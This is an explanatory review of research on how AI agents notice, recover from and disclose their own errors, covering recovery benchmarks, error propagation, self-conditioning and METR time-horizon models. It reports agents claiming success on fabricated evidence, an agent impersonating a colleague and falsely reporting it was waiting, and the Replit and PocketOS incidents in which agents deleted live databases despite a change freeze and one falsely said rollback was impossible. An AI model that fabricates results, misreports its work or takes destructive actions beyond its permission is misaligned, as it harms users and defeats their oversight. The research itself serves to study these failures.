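A programmed check of the final state scored these runs, whereas an AI judge determined the success rates in the table. The two sets of percentages aren't comparable, since for one agent the programmed check passed more than 30% of both aware and unaware runs, above the highest success rate in the table. The small gap between aware and unaware runs is more informative than the pass rates themselves.

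An earlier test with shorter tasks also found that agents can notice errors about equally often but differ in their ability to recover from them. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, restarted agents no more than five steps after an error and found that they noticed between 5.9% and 65.4% of errors, depending on the agent. GPT 5.1 noticed 33.9% on its own and 34.6% when paired with Jedi-7B, a smaller model, in a system that separates planning from locating items on the screen. But when restarted five steps after the error, the pair completed 29.1% of tasks, while GPT 5.1 alone completed 11.2%.

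### Training agents to notice

Agents get better at noticing their own errors when they are trained on the right examples. Hu and colleagues produced 8,577 examples by restarting Qwen3.5-35B-A3B after errors on a separate set of tasks and giving it a hint that named the wrong step. If it still failed, they added the conflicting evidence, then the affected data, and finally let a teacher model try. They kept only the continuations that completed the task, removed the hints, and trained the original model on what remained so that it would learn to find errors without help.

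The researchers also trained a copy of the model on a matched amount of successful work from the same tasks, because any extra practice on them might have helped. The table gives results on the original model's own failures, averaged over the six distances, and on MyPCBench from a clean start.

| Training examples | Awareness | Success after restart | Success from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
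| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries from errors | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

Training on recovery examples raised awareness of errors by 15.3 percentage points, while training on successful runs raised it by only 3.7, so most of the gain came from seeing errors corrected. The trained model completed more parts of the tasks but still very rarely recovered fully. It noticed 25.0% of Kimi-K3's errors immediately after they occurred, compared with 13.9% for Kimi-K3 itself. The comparison put Kimi-K3 at a disadvantage because the errors came from its own failures, and the trained model's lead had disappeared by 20 steps after the error.

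The source of the errors in the training examples also matters. In a smaller training experiment by Bu and colleagues, adding examples of reflection on human errors raised awareness only from 15.6% to 17.2%. Replacing them with reflection on agents' errors raised it to 26.6%. People demonstrating a computer task mostly make errors such as misclicks, which give an agent little practice at questioning a bad plan.

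Every starting state in CUA-Recovery contained an error, so an agent that always expressed doubt would score 100% for awareness. Hu and colleagues don't report how often their trained model doubted correct work, but its better results from a clean start suggest that false alarms weren't a serious problem. Too much training in reflection can still do harm. When Bu and colleagues made reflection 10% of the training examples, their model succeeded on 21.4% of tasks in OSWorld, a standard computer-use test. At 30%, success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no reflection examples.

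## How an uncorrected error spreads through a task

An error that an agent misses stays in its files and in its record of the task, and the agent's later steps build on both. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced this in coding agents, from the error that decided a run's outcome to the run's last step.

The agents typed commands into a terminal to complete tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that checks only the final state of the computer. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted 89 tasks in each of three scaffolds. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. All seven models came out in 2025, and the best combination of model and scaffold passed only 45% of its runs. Current agents are much stronger, so the exact step counts may not carry over to them.

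### From the error to the first visible sign

Annotators marked three steps in each failed run. The decisive error, t_err, is the error they judged in hindsight to have led to the failure. The first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message, is t_obs. The point of no return, t_lock, is the step after which the agent never got back on course. The time left for repair is t_lock − t_err. An AI model drafted the labels, and two people read each failed run in full and decided the final labels, with high agreement.

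Half of the failed runs contained their decisive error by step 7, although the median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median point of no return came at about step 12, and the first visible sign of the error at about step 16, roughly ten steps after the error. The agent had a median of only one step to repair the error, which is shorter than the gap between steps 7 and 12 because runs varied widely. In 39% of them, the decisive error was also the point of no return, while in 239 runs the agent had more than ten steps to repair it.

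The point of no return describes what the agents did, and recovery may still have been possible after it. Zhao and colleagues therefore call these errors only "empirically" unrecoverable. In the restart tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT 5.5 sometimes completed a task it had failed, even when it resumed 25 steps after the root cause.

One run by GPT-5 shows how long an error can stay hidden. The agent had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The move failed without printing anything, but a successful move prints nothing either, so the agent assumed it was in the right place. At step 6, which the annotators marked as the point of no return, it tried to set up a Git branch, again saw no output and carried on. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder without seeing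 an error message. At step 23, it tried to add the pages to the repository, and Git finally reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

At step 3, the agent could have found the error by checking in the terminal which folder it was in. By step 23, it would have had to find the repository, move a whole site into it and redo the Git setup to fix the error.

Outside observers also struggle to catch such errors in time. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening parts of 600 runs and judge whether each had already passed the point of no return. When it knew only the task's name, it identified 18.2% of the runs that had passed that point, and this rose to 28.8% when it also knew the requirements. It gave a warning before the point of no return in fewer than 9% of failures.

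### What the decisive errors were

In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it. This was the largest category for every combination of model and scaffold, with shares from 44% to 80%. Missing knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8% of failed runs, and most of the rest came from obstacles in the environment. The most common specific causes were acting on an unchecked assumption (30.7% of all failed runs), lacking required knowledge (24.0%) and neglecting a stated requirement (14.9%).

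In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at a given location. It began its command with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got an error because the computer had no such program. It then tried to create the folder without `sudo` and, if that worked, to create a user group with `sudo`, and got the same error. Since the second half runs only if the first half succeeds, the error meant that the agent had just created the folder. But it concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder elsewhere. Its last check listed the administrator account as the folder's owner, which suggests that the agent had full rights all along.

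Zhao and colleagues class this as misuse of information, though one could also say that the agent didn't know what the message implied. Choosing between the two categories is partly a matter of judgement, so the 57.9% is less exact than it looks. Still, a wrong belief about the situation seems to be a common starting point in other kinds of work. In the 95 failed runs by teams of agents that Wang and colleagues studied, the original error came at a median of 18% of the way through. The largest group of these errors, 42%, were wrong decisions that agents made with adequate information.

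### Responding to signs of trouble

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. These recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12.

Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). When signals appeared, the agent acted on at least one in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether a signal appears than on whether the agent acts on it.

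The gap probably overstates the difference in how agents respond, because only responses before the point of no return counted. A successful run has no such point, so the agent had the whole run to respond. In failed runs, the first sign of an error often came too late for a response to count. The website agent, for example, received no error message until 17 steps after its point of no return. So part of the difference between success and failure is luck in how soon an error becomes visible.

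### After the point of no return

Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after the point of no return. In the rest, the agent kept working without getting closer to finishing. The table groups the failed runs by what the agent mostly did after that point. Every step after that point counts as wasted.

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
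| Running checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Giving up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claiming success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had detected that something was wrong but kept their first diagnosis, much as people do when they fixate on one. This was also common among the teams that Wang and colleagues studied. The teams responded to trouble in 34 of the 95 failed runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the wrong belief or data. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the wrong belief, so the same loop came back in another form. The count covers only failed runs, so it leaves out most responses that worked.

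Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the agent had not copied the repository and its account still had the wrong name.

### Fabricated success

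Some agents invented evidence that they had finished. Fabricated success was the main behaviour in 15% of the failed coding runs and appeared in 26%. In 84% of these cases, it began at or after the point of no return. Zhao and colleagues infer that fabrication is a response to a failure the agent can't repair rather than a cause of one.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that fakes a result usually stops trying to get a real one, so annotators would tend to put the point of no return at or before the fabrication. Fabrication can also start a failure. Wang and colleagues traced 25 of their 95 failed runs to an agent claiming a fact, search result or check it had never obtained, or giving a tool a made-up placeholder. Their agents mostly answered questions, where a made-up fact can go straight into the answer, whereas a coding agent's fabrication has to get past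 a test.

An agent can falsely claim success because it misjudges its own work, without inventing evidence. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents operate robots, Anthropic's Claude Code claimed to have finished in 82.1% of its failed attempts and OpenAI's Codex in 70.9%. In most of these cases, the final images the agent had received contained evidence of the failure, since a separate AI judge that saw only those images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

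### Sudden failure or gradual drift

Errors tend to cluster. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. As runs went on, more of the mistakes were consequences of earlier ones, and the share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

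These figures don't prove that one wrong step causes the next, because they pool easy and hard tasks. A hard task would produce many wrong steps close together even if each arose independently.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compared runs of the same model on the same task, using 515 model-task pairs in which the model succeeded on some of its three attempts and failed on others. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most successful runs used. An agent that called a tool outside this list was 22.7 percentage points more likely to do so again on its next call. Yet successful and failed runs did not clearly differ in which tools they chose through the first half. Lee concludes that agents fail by drifting gradually rather than by making one decisive early mistake.

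Lee's measure covers only which tools an agent calls, not what it does with them, which may help explain why the result seems to contradict the median decisive error at step 7. The website agent used suitable tools but wrote its pages in the wrong folder, so Lee's measure would have missed its error for most of the run. Zhao and colleagues looked for a decisive error in every failed run, so their method picks out a single step even when a failure built up slowly. Rahman and colleagues, who didn't require one, found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs. Early decisive errors and gradual drift probably both occur, and how common each appears depends on the method.

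### The self-conditioning effect

Errors may cluster partly because the model's input includes its own earlier mistakes. A language model learns largely by predicting how a text continues, and a likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-conditioning.

Longer tasks are harder even without self-conditioning, because each step is another chance to make an error. A model that has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, and never repairs an error has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Self-conditioning would add more errors after the first by making each step less accurate as errors accumulate.

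To test for it, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers scored each addition separately, even if the earlier total was wrong. If the correct total was 40 but the model had reached 50, and the next word was worth 7, 57 counted as correct. A fall in accuracy therefore meant that the model was making more new errors, not carrying old ones forward.

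Accuracy fell over the turns, which could have been due to the growing length of the record or to the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record had no errors, so length alone did some harm. It fell further as they inserted more errors.

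Larger models handled long tasks better than smaller ones, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers in the record were correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at matching whatever pattern the record contains, including a pattern of mistakes.

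Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their training rewards correct results, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Asking models to check their earlier work was less reliable. It helped some of them at first, but the checks used up the space for the record of earlier turns, and the Qwen3 reasoning models made arithmetic errors while checking.

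Reasoning doesn't protect models in every setting. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a limited allowance for reasoning. They put wrong answers into the conversation as if the model had given them earlier, then asked the same question again. Accuracy on problems about shapes fell in all three models, by an average of 37%. In this test, a model could repeat the wrong answer, whereas each turn of the addition task brought a new word. An agent faces both situations because it may retry a failed step or move on to a new one.

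Neither experiment used agents working on real tasks. Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These shares are rough estimates because they are based on whether agents repeated earlier mistakes, which can also happen for other reasons.

### Errors that outlast the conversation

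Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, show that starting a new conversation doesn't solve the problem, because errors in the record are only part of it. They gave ten coding agents, using models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests on real software projects. Each request started a new conversation, but the agent worked on the code left by earlier requests and was not told whether that code was correct.

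A request failed about twice as often when the code it built on contained a failure from an earlier request. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 96.5% of requests when no earlier request had failed, 93.6% when one had, and 78.1% when three or more had. Harder projects could produce the same pattern, so Cuadron and Gupta also ran the same requests on the developers' own code. The failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points higher on the broken code. Agents fixed 14% to 33% of the failing tests by the end of a chain of requests, so most of the failures remained in the code that later requests built on.

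Removing the error from the record can even make matters worse. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes tests on 319 saved states in which an agent had already stored a wrong value. Replacing the wrong call in the record with the correct one, without fixing the stored value, did harm. The agent then had a record of making the correct call and no longer had the entry that could have helped it find the error.

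## Whether AI agents can repair what they got wrong

An agent that has made an error needs to undo it, finish the job and tell the user what happened, and it can do any one of these without the others. The agent in the roaming example could switch off the daughter's line but leave the customer abroad without data, or explain and apologise without changing either line.

In November 2026, Dokme and colleagues published *SecondChance*, a test that scores these achievements separately.

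### Resuming from the same mistake

Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, first attempted 487 tasks from τ²-Bench, AppWorld and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In BFCL, an agent works through a series of scripted requests. A program flagged changes that departed from each task's reference solution, and the researchers used a fixed procedure to select 129 errors from these changes, all made by the models themselves.

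For each error, the researchers saved the conversation and the state of the simulated system immediately after it. Twelve models then resumed from that point, so all of them faced the same mistakes. Each did so under four conditions:

- no help;
- a one-sentence notice that an earlier action was a mistake;
- the same notice with the exact action named;
- a repair plan, which added what the action had changed, how to undo it if the researchers knew a way, and when to consult the user.

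There were 5,760 runs in total. A run counted as a complete recovery only if the agent corrected the error, left other protected data intact and passed the task's own test. In tasks with a simulated user, the agent also had to meet the user's goal, follow company policy, tell the user about the error and make no false claims.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | Other 11 models: corrected | Other 11 models: complete recovery |
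|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Notice of an error | 21% | 15% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Location of the error | 27% | 16% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 8.7% | 3.8% |

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% when given a plan. Telling the models that they had made an error, or which action was wrong, made almost no difference. So failing to notice errors can't be the only obstacle, at least for these models. They could see the wrong action in the record but did not work out what it had changed or how to reverse it.

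GPT-6.1-sol was a partial exception. In the τ²-Bench tasks, its complete recovery rate rose with each level of help, from 21% to 24%, 29% and then 34%. The pooled figures don't show this rise because in BFCL it did slightly worse with a notice or a location than with no help.

### Fixing without finishing, and finishing without fixing

With a repair plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 errors in τ²-Bench but never met the user's goal. GPT-5.4-mini corrected six and met the user's goal in one of those cases. In BFCL, which has no live user, agents still left the task unfinished in about half of the runs where they corrected the error.

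Dokme and colleagues also gave ten models the exact calls that would correct 18 of the BFCL errors. Compared with giving them an ordinary plan, this raised the share of errors corrected by 14.4 percentage points, but it raised complete recoveries by only 3.3 points, an increase that could be due to chance. The models could carry out a repair they were given, but they often couldn't resume the task afterwards.

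In other runs, the agent finished the task but did not repair the damage. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed the test in 14 to 18 of its 38 τ²-Bench runs at every level of help, but without a plan it corrected no errors. As mentioned earlier, the agent left the error in place in 40 of 84 passing AppWorld runs. In some of these, it had made a payment twice and never recovered the money.

Agents sometimes undid corrections. In BFCL, agents with a plan corrected the error in 84 runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them. The same happened in 4 of 58 such runs in τ²-Bench and 1 of 26 in AppWorld. In a separate check, the researchers' software corrected the error before handing over to the agents, which still undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. An agent that checks its repair only once, immediately after making it, would miss these reversals.

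### Telling the user

Dokme and colleagues measured how often agents disclosed their errors, using the 18 τ²-Bench errors with a known fix. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its runs. No other model did so in more than 6%, even after being told there had been a mistake.

The repair plan reminded agents to explain the error, and six of the models then did so in more than 60% of their runs. But the small model gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of its runs with a plan and didn't correct it in any of them. In 26% of its runs, it also made further changes to the line affected by the error, for example by buying data for it. An AI model judged whether agents had acknowledged the error, and nobody checked its judgements against people's, but the gap between GPT-6.1-sol and the rest is too wide for a few misjudged runs to explain.

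Whether an agent should ask before making a repair is less clear. The main score required only that it tell the user at some point, because the correction restores what belonged to the user and asking takes another turn. When given only the location of the error, GPT-6.1-sol usually fixed it first and mentioned it afterwards. Most of those recoveries don't count under a stricter score that requires the user to agree first. In a repeat with three runs per error, the stricter score reduced its complete recoveries from 32 to 2 of 54. When the model was given a plan that included asking, they fell only from 44 to 43. The model seems able to ask for consent but rarely does unless instructed to.

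### How far the SecondChance figures reach

Ten of the twelve models are open-weight, and several have only a few billion parameters. The other two are from OpenAI and were not tested on the AppWorld tasks, so GPT-6.1-sol was given only 75 of the 129 errors. It also ran with a low limit on reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence of the best that current agents can do.

Most runs began from another model's history, including all of GPT-6.1-sol's. This makes the comparison fair, but an agent may handle another model's history differently from its own. The errors are also typical of open-weight models, and a stronger model might never have made many of them.

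Many of the errors may have had no remedy. Before the test, the researchers demonstrated a fix for 57 errors and proved that 15 were impossible to fix. They couldn't determine whether the other 57 were fixable, and the models corrected only four of those. On the fixable errors that it faced, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries with a plan, twice its overall rate. But 12 of the 57 fixable errors were never corrected by any model.

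### When the fault lies outside the agent

Most earlier tests of recovery created a problem in the agent's environment. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gave models 830 questions to answer by finding and calling the right functions from a set of 4,450. The software disabled the first suitable function the agent tried and notified the agent, but there was always another way to reach the answer. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o.

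These models are now old, so the test is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that an agent can have exact information about what went wrong and still fail to work around it. Much of the difficulty was in searching through the available functions. When Qwen 2.5, one of the models tested, had only three functions, disabling one lowered its performance only slightly. The agents also had nothing to clean up, because a disabled function had changed nothing.

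*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder kind of fault, in which a change goes through but its confirmation is lost. For example, an agent renews a subscription, and the connection drops after the payment service takes the money. The agent sees a timeout and can't tell whether the payment went through. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice.

The researchers ran each task both with and without the fault. If C_i is 1 when the agent succeeds on trial i without the fault, and F_i is 1 when it succeeds with the fault, their recovery rate is

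R = Σ C_i·F_i / Σ C_i.

The recovery rate counts only tasks that the agent could complete without the fault, a missing confirmation. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of trials without the fault, and they recovered in 46.7% of those when the confirmation went missing. In a later extension, the software repeated any failed call up to three times, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 each recovered in about 21% of trials. These rates are uncertain because the test has only 12 tasks, and the plausible range for Gemini is 3% to 44%.

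The timing of the fault mattered more than the model. With the same retry rule, Gemini and GLM recovered 78% of the time if the connection dropped before anything had changed, because repeating the call was harmless. When the fault came partway through a change, they never recovered in the four tasks tested. In one of these, the interrupted attempt had left a lock file behind, and Git would not run until someone removed it. Having the software inspect the system before retrying didn't help in that task, since it had no way to delete the file.

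When Sah and colleagues made all the simulated services ignore repeated requests, recovery after a lost confirmation rose to 97%. The models had not changed, so most of the earlier failures came from the retry rule in the scaffold and from services that accepted duplicates.

Retrying doesn't fix an error that gives no signal. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a chain of arithmetic steps while researchers introduced faults. When a tool failed, the model did the arithmetic itself and recovered in all 30 runs. When the fault was misleading material in its context, conflicting results from other agents, or a step taken too early, it never recovered, and retrying only reproduced the mistake. The exact rates mean little, because the chain was artificial and recovery from tool faults fell to 70% when the researchers reworded the problem as a business task. But the difference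 in recovery between faults that give a signal and faults that don't fits the other evidence.

### Taking over a failed attempt

*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from the agent company Letta, describes a test of whether a model can rescue another model's failed work. GPT-4o-mini first attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench, and stronger models then took over its failed runs. The stronger models scored 11.2% on average, compared with 26.3% when they started Terminal-Bench tasks from scratch. Some of this drop may reflect harder tasks, because the test kept only those that GPT-4o-mini had failed.

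A more informative comparison varied what the new model received from the failed run. Models did worst with the full list of actions, better with a summary, and best when they saw only the files the run had left behind. Seeing more of the record made recovery worse, even though it could have helped models find the mistake. This resembles the self-conditioning effect. Models also ranked differently at recovery than from a clean start. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first to third, while GPT-5 came first despite scoring much lower than Claude from a clean start.

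People who make a mistake in a document often press Undo until it looks right, then continue from there. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested whether computer-use agents do the same. They replayed a successful run to an intermediate point, then had a model take the task off course. The agent then had to return to the intermediate point.

Two screens can look identical while a hidden setting differs, so the screen alone isn't enough to judge whether an agent has recovered from its error. The researchers therefore replayed the rest of the successful run from wherever the agent ended up. They counted the agent as recovered if those actions still completed the task and the screen matched the original.

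When the agents carried on working without being told to restore the earlier state, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had limited success at restoring it, and the strongest open model, EvoCUA-32B, succeeded less than 1% of the time. An explicit instruction to restore it raised success by about 18 percentage points on average. The general-purpose models improved most, and the open models trained specially for computer use improved least. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken the ability to go back.

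The criterion is strict enough to penalise a reasonable way of fixing errors. An agent that typed a heading in the wrong font could select the text and change the font without returning to an earlier state, and this might still count as a failure. The low scores show that agents seldom retrace their steps, but they don't show that agents can't repair errors.

Trying to return to an earlier state can also do harm. When the researchers added a restoring step to ordinary tasks, Qwen3.5-9B improved by about two points and EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, but these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The researchers did find agents that returned to the wrong state and carried on as if it were the right one. One of them scrolled for a font in a menu that was no longer open.

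### Why recovery rates differ so much

Published recovery rates range from under 1% to 95%. Most of this spread comes from differences in which errors researchers counted and how they defined recovery.

| Study | Errors counted | What counted as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI | All errors that an AI model found in ordinary coding runs | The AI model judged that the agent had recovered | 95.0% in passed runs, 73.5% in failed runs |
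| Duan and colleagues | All annotated errors in ordinary browser and desktop runs | The agent resolved the local problem | 52% |
| Sah and colleagues | Lost confirmations, in trials that succeeded without the fault | The agent finished the task with no duplicates | 46.7%, or about 21% for two newer models |
| Hu and colleagues | Agents' own errors that had already led to failure | The agent completed the task in at least one of three runs | 0–25.5% |
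| Dokme and colleagues | Wrong changes to stored data, mostly inherited | Complete recovery, without help | 16% for the best model, 0.7% for the rest |
| Bang and colleagues | Errors that the researchers introduced | The agent restored the earlier state, without instruction | Under 1% for the best open model |

Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) reports the highest recovery figures, based on about 4,000 errors by eight models. The most common error was a badly formed command, which usually produces a clear message and has a standard fix. Agents recovered from 85% of these errors, but from only 35% of those caused by the network. Snorkel AI concludes that recovering from errors, more than avoiding them, separates passed runs from failed ones. This is partly true by definition, because an agent can hardly pass a test without getting past the errors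 that block it.

Duan and colleagues also counted every error in ordinary runs, including those the agent fixed a step later, while Hu and colleagues counted only errors that an agent had failed to undo the first time. This difference alone can produce a wide gap in recovery rates. Suppose an agent makes 80 errors that trigger a message and repairs 95% of them, and makes 20 silent errors and repairs 10%. Duan and colleagues' method would give it a recovery rate of 78%. Hu and colleagues' method would restart it from the 22 unrepaired errors, 18 of them silent, and give a rate of about 25% if its chances of repairing each kind stayed the same.

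Dokme and colleagues started their agents immediately after each error, before they had a chance to repair it. But they excluded failed calls, since these change nothing, and kept errors for which the system had usually reported success. The agents then had to finish the whole task and, where there was a user, admit the error to them. GPT-6.1-sol's recovery rate depended on which errors were included. Unaided, it completed 21% of recoveries on all the τ²-Bench errors, but 37% on the fixable ones in the repeated runs.

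A company can best estimate how often its agent will need help from studies that count every error. The lower figures better indicate whether the agent can repair the damage that remains.

### Errors that agents can't undo

Whether an error can be undone depends on the system around the agent, and agents can be wrong about whether undoing it is possible. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit and had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

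When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted that it had run commands without permission and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". According to his posts in the AI Incident Database, it also told him that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew, for *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, that the agent had "hallucinated" the claim, and that the company now makes it search Replit's documentation before answering such questions.

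The agent had disclosed its error in dramatic terms, but it was wrong about what mattered most to the user, which was whether the data could be recovered. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have rebuilt the database from scratch or let the saved copies lapse, which could have made the loss permanent. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account. The episode suggests that people need to check an agent's reports of errors against the system, just as they do its reports of success.

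People can also misjudge what is recoverable. In April 2026 an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single call also wiped the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The cloud provider at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the provider later recovered it and then extended its policy of delaying deletions.

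In both cases, a copy survived because someone other than the agent had kept one. Other actions leave no copy to restore. A bank transfer, for instance, is hard to reverse once someone else has the money.

Dokme and colleagues traced how long repair remained possible after 30 of the BFCL errors. In 14 cases it was possible until the end of the run, in nine the wrong action itself made it impossible, and the other seven were unclear. In one of the nine, a user asked the agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for this, so it ordered a share and told the user the stock was on the list. The trading system could cancel the order but not erase it, so the researchers counted the error as impossible to correct. A user might still be content with a cancelled order if the agent cancels it before the purchase goes through.

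## How the risk of failure changes as a task goes on

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and on long tasks they fall faster for AI agents than for people. Some analysts have suggested that this is because people correct their errors better. If people fix mistakes as they work, their risk of failing in the next hour should fall the longer they have worked without failing, while an agent that leaves its mistakes in place would run the same risk in the tenth hour as in the first. Researchers could then compare error handling using only records of which tasks succeeded or failed.

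The curves do differ in the data. But several other things can cause that difference, and at least one of them, the variety of the tasks, certainly contributes to it.

### METR's tasks and time horizons

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Its researchers gave people and agents the same tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports each agent's time horizon, calculated from the results. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

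METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an agent's time horizon. METR hires professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An agent then makes several independent attempts at each task, normally six, and a program scores them. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's chance of success, which falls in an S shape as the logarithm of task length rises. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

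The horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, re-tested 14 models and estimated that the horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The 50% horizon was under 4 minutes for two early versions of GPT-4 and 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729) for Claude Opus 4.5.

METR's tasks are now too easy to measure newer models reliably. The journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to find its upper limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Six months later, METR's capability update, *AI R&D-relevant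 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still described capabilities as getting harder to measure. Analyses of the curve's shape therefore stop at models from the first half of 2026.

### A constant hazard rate

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need. This would happen if a long task were a chain of subtasks, each with its own independent risk, and the agent had to succeed at all of them. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate. An agent that completes half of all four-hour tasks would complete a quarter of eight-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon of four hours would be a half-life.

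The model uses only one number per agent, and Ord judged that it fitted METR's data on agents about as well as the logistic curve, which uses two. Under the model, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error. The 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

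People's results did not fit a constant hazard rate. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so a constant rate would leave them with 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting subtasks they had failed earlier, and he took the constant rate among agents as a sign that they were poor at recovering from mistakes. But he also mentioned that the human result might arise because METR's curve pools people of different ability. Such a pool would show a falling hazard rate even if each person's rate were constant.

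### A hazard rate that can change

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive. It lets the hazard rate rise or fall. With T50 as the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ).

The shape parameter κ determines whether the hazard rate rises or falls as a task goes on. When κ is 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's half-life. The rate rises when κ is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls when κ is below 1. Each time the task doubles in length, the hazard rate is multiplied by 2^(κ−1), so it drops by 24% when κ is 0.6 and by 35% when κ is 0.37.

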